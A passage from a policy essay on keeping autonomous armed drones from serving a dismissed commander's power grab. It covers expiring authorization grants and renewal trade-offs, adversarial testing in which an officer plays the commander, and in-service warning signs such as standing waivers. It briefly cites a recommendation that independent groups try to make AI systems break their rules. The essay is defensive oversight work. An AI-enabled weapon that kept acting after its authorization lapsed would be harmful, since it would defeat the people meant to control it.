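| 12 hours | 12 hours | 50% | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 100% | 3 hours |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 100% | 4 hours |

Shortening the expiry period from 24 hours to six cuts the longest lock-in by three-quarters but quadruples the time the drones are disarmed. Three hours without drones may be tolerable on a quiet front but could be disastrous during an attack, and the enemy can time its jamming to coincide with one.

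Renewing early improves the trade-off considerably. If the drones renew six-hour grants every hour while they have contact, each grant has between five and six hours left when the jamming starts. The drones are then disarmed for only 30 minutes on average, less than with 24-hour grants renewed once a day, and the longest lock-in is still six hours. The average lock-in rises from three hours to five and a half, but a plotter who can choose when to act could already get nearly six.

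Early renewal has drawbacks. The valley's 200 drones would generate 4,800 requests a day instead of 800, so the office would almost certainly have to sign them automatically. A cumulative cap would have to count hours rather than renewals, because a cap on renewals would be reached six times as fast. The advantage also disappears in long outages. Twelve hours of jamming would disarm drones on hourly renewal for an average of six and a half hours, compared with three hours for drones with 24-hour grants.

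The designer should therefore start with how long the unit is usually out of contact. If most outages last under five hours, six-hour grants renewed hourly will disrupt the unit very little. Hourly renewal doesn't help the armed boat, because it is out of contact for all 72 hours of its patrol.

### Testing with the commander as the adversary

All these figures hold only if the limits work against someone with the commander's credentials, staff and access to the hangar. Ordinary weapons testing may never check that. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", but doesn't list the commander among those adversaries, so a test team could comply by simulating only enemy attacks.

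Someone outside the command has to run the test. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an obvious candidate in the United States. The director oversees realistic testing of weapons before and after fielding, and already approves operational test plans for major programs and others under the office's oversight. The director would be independent enough to test a colonel's unit, but works in the same department as the defense secretary, so a second team that reports to the legislature should repeat the most important tests. Forethought similarly recommends that several independent groups try to make AI systems break their rules, and that developers make their security robust against their own senior executives.

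An experienced officer should play the dismissed commander, with everything a real one would have: valid credentials, loyal technicians, the base's radios and physical access to the drones. The drones carry no live weapons. The exercise starts with a mock dismissal at a time the unit doesn't know in advance, and the team measures how long it takes until the last drone stops carrying out attack orders. The unit passes only if that time is no longer than the designer calculated. The team times the last drone rather than taking an average because one drone that still carries out attack orders a month later is a failure, even if 199 others stop on time.

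| What the team attempts | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Renewing after the dismissal with valid credentials | No drone accepts a new grant |
| Collecting renewals before the dismissal | The stock never exceeds the preloaded total that the outside office set |
| Using fresh drones, a deputy or a newly declared operation | All grants count against the same budget and end by the same final date |
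| Changing the time, area or targets after approval | The drones do not arm, and the outside office learns of the attempt |
| Cutting the drones off from outside signals | Every grant still ends on time |
| Claiming an emergency to get a waiver | Nobody waives a limit on the commander's word alone |
| Shutting down or taking over the renewal office | Loyal units keep enough weapons to defend the government |

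The last row is there to catch a design that passes by disarming everyone. The team should also send proper requests during jamming and staff shortages, and record how many loyal units lose their drones by mistake.

Testing the approvers requires different methods because it concerns what people do under pressure. The team can mix improper requests into the ordinary ones without telling the approvers which are which, and intercept any improper request that an approver signs before it reaches a drone. Some of the proper requests should look odd, or an approver could score well by refusing anything unusual.

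If an approver refused all 30 improper requests, *p* could still be close to 10%, since an approver with a 10% chance of consenting would refuse 30 in a row about 4% of the time. Ruling out anything above 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 refusals in a row. For lock-in, 30 may be enough, because a *p* of 10% adds less than three hours to a 24-hour grant on average. But no exercise can subject an approver to a real threat from armed soldiers, so these tests measure carelessness and provide little evidence about capture.

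The tests need repeating. The Department of Defense requires further testing when a fielded system changes, to check that critical safety features still work. A designer should put the expiry time, the geofence and the signature check on the list of those features, so that a routine update can't weaken them unnoticed. The directive's separate testing rules still apply when the senior review is waived, so a waiver is no reason to skip these tests. Only people outside the command should receive the detailed results, because a list of failed tests would also help a plotter.

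### Warning signs in service

Limits can pass every test and then become less effective in daily use. The Department of Defense already expects its officials to verify, before fielding a weapon, that someone will monitor changes in how people use it. This monitoring is meant to catch failures, but it could also collect data on whether the limits still restrain anyone.

**Rising renewal counts** are the easiest sign to measure. If a command's operations used to end after four or five renewals and now routinely run to the cap, the cap has become the normal length. The cause may be a longer war, which a reviewer can test by comparing the command with others on the same front and checking whether its total drone-hours are also rising.

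**Standing waivers** are temporary exceptions that are renewed repeatedly. An office might let certain drones accept 72-hour grants until Friday, then renew the exception every Friday for three months. Each exception expires on time, but the actual ceiling for those drones is 72 hours for all three months, while the written ceiling is still 24. If the unit needs 72 hours permanently, the office should openly raise the written ceiling and calculate the longer lock-in.

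Identical justifications suggest that nobody is deciding. If thirty requests for preloaded grants all cite "expected jamming" in the same words, a busy clerk may have used a template, or the jamming may have stopped weeks ago. The reviewer can compare the stated reason with the unit's radio logs. Fast approval is a less reliable sign, because an approver who signs 200 renewals in a minute may have made one careful check, covering all of them, that the commander still holds office.

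Other signs include missing load records, a geofence that moves a little nearer to the capital with each grant, and an approver who has not refused or shortened anything in a year. Most will have innocent explanations, and none proves that a commander is plotting. They still matter in a loyal unit, because the next commander inherits any exceptions that have built up.

Someone outside both the command and the renewal office should review the figures every month, because a captured approver would not report them. When the figures look wrong, an unannounced dismissal drill in that unit will show how long its lock-in has become, without anyone having to accuse the commander.
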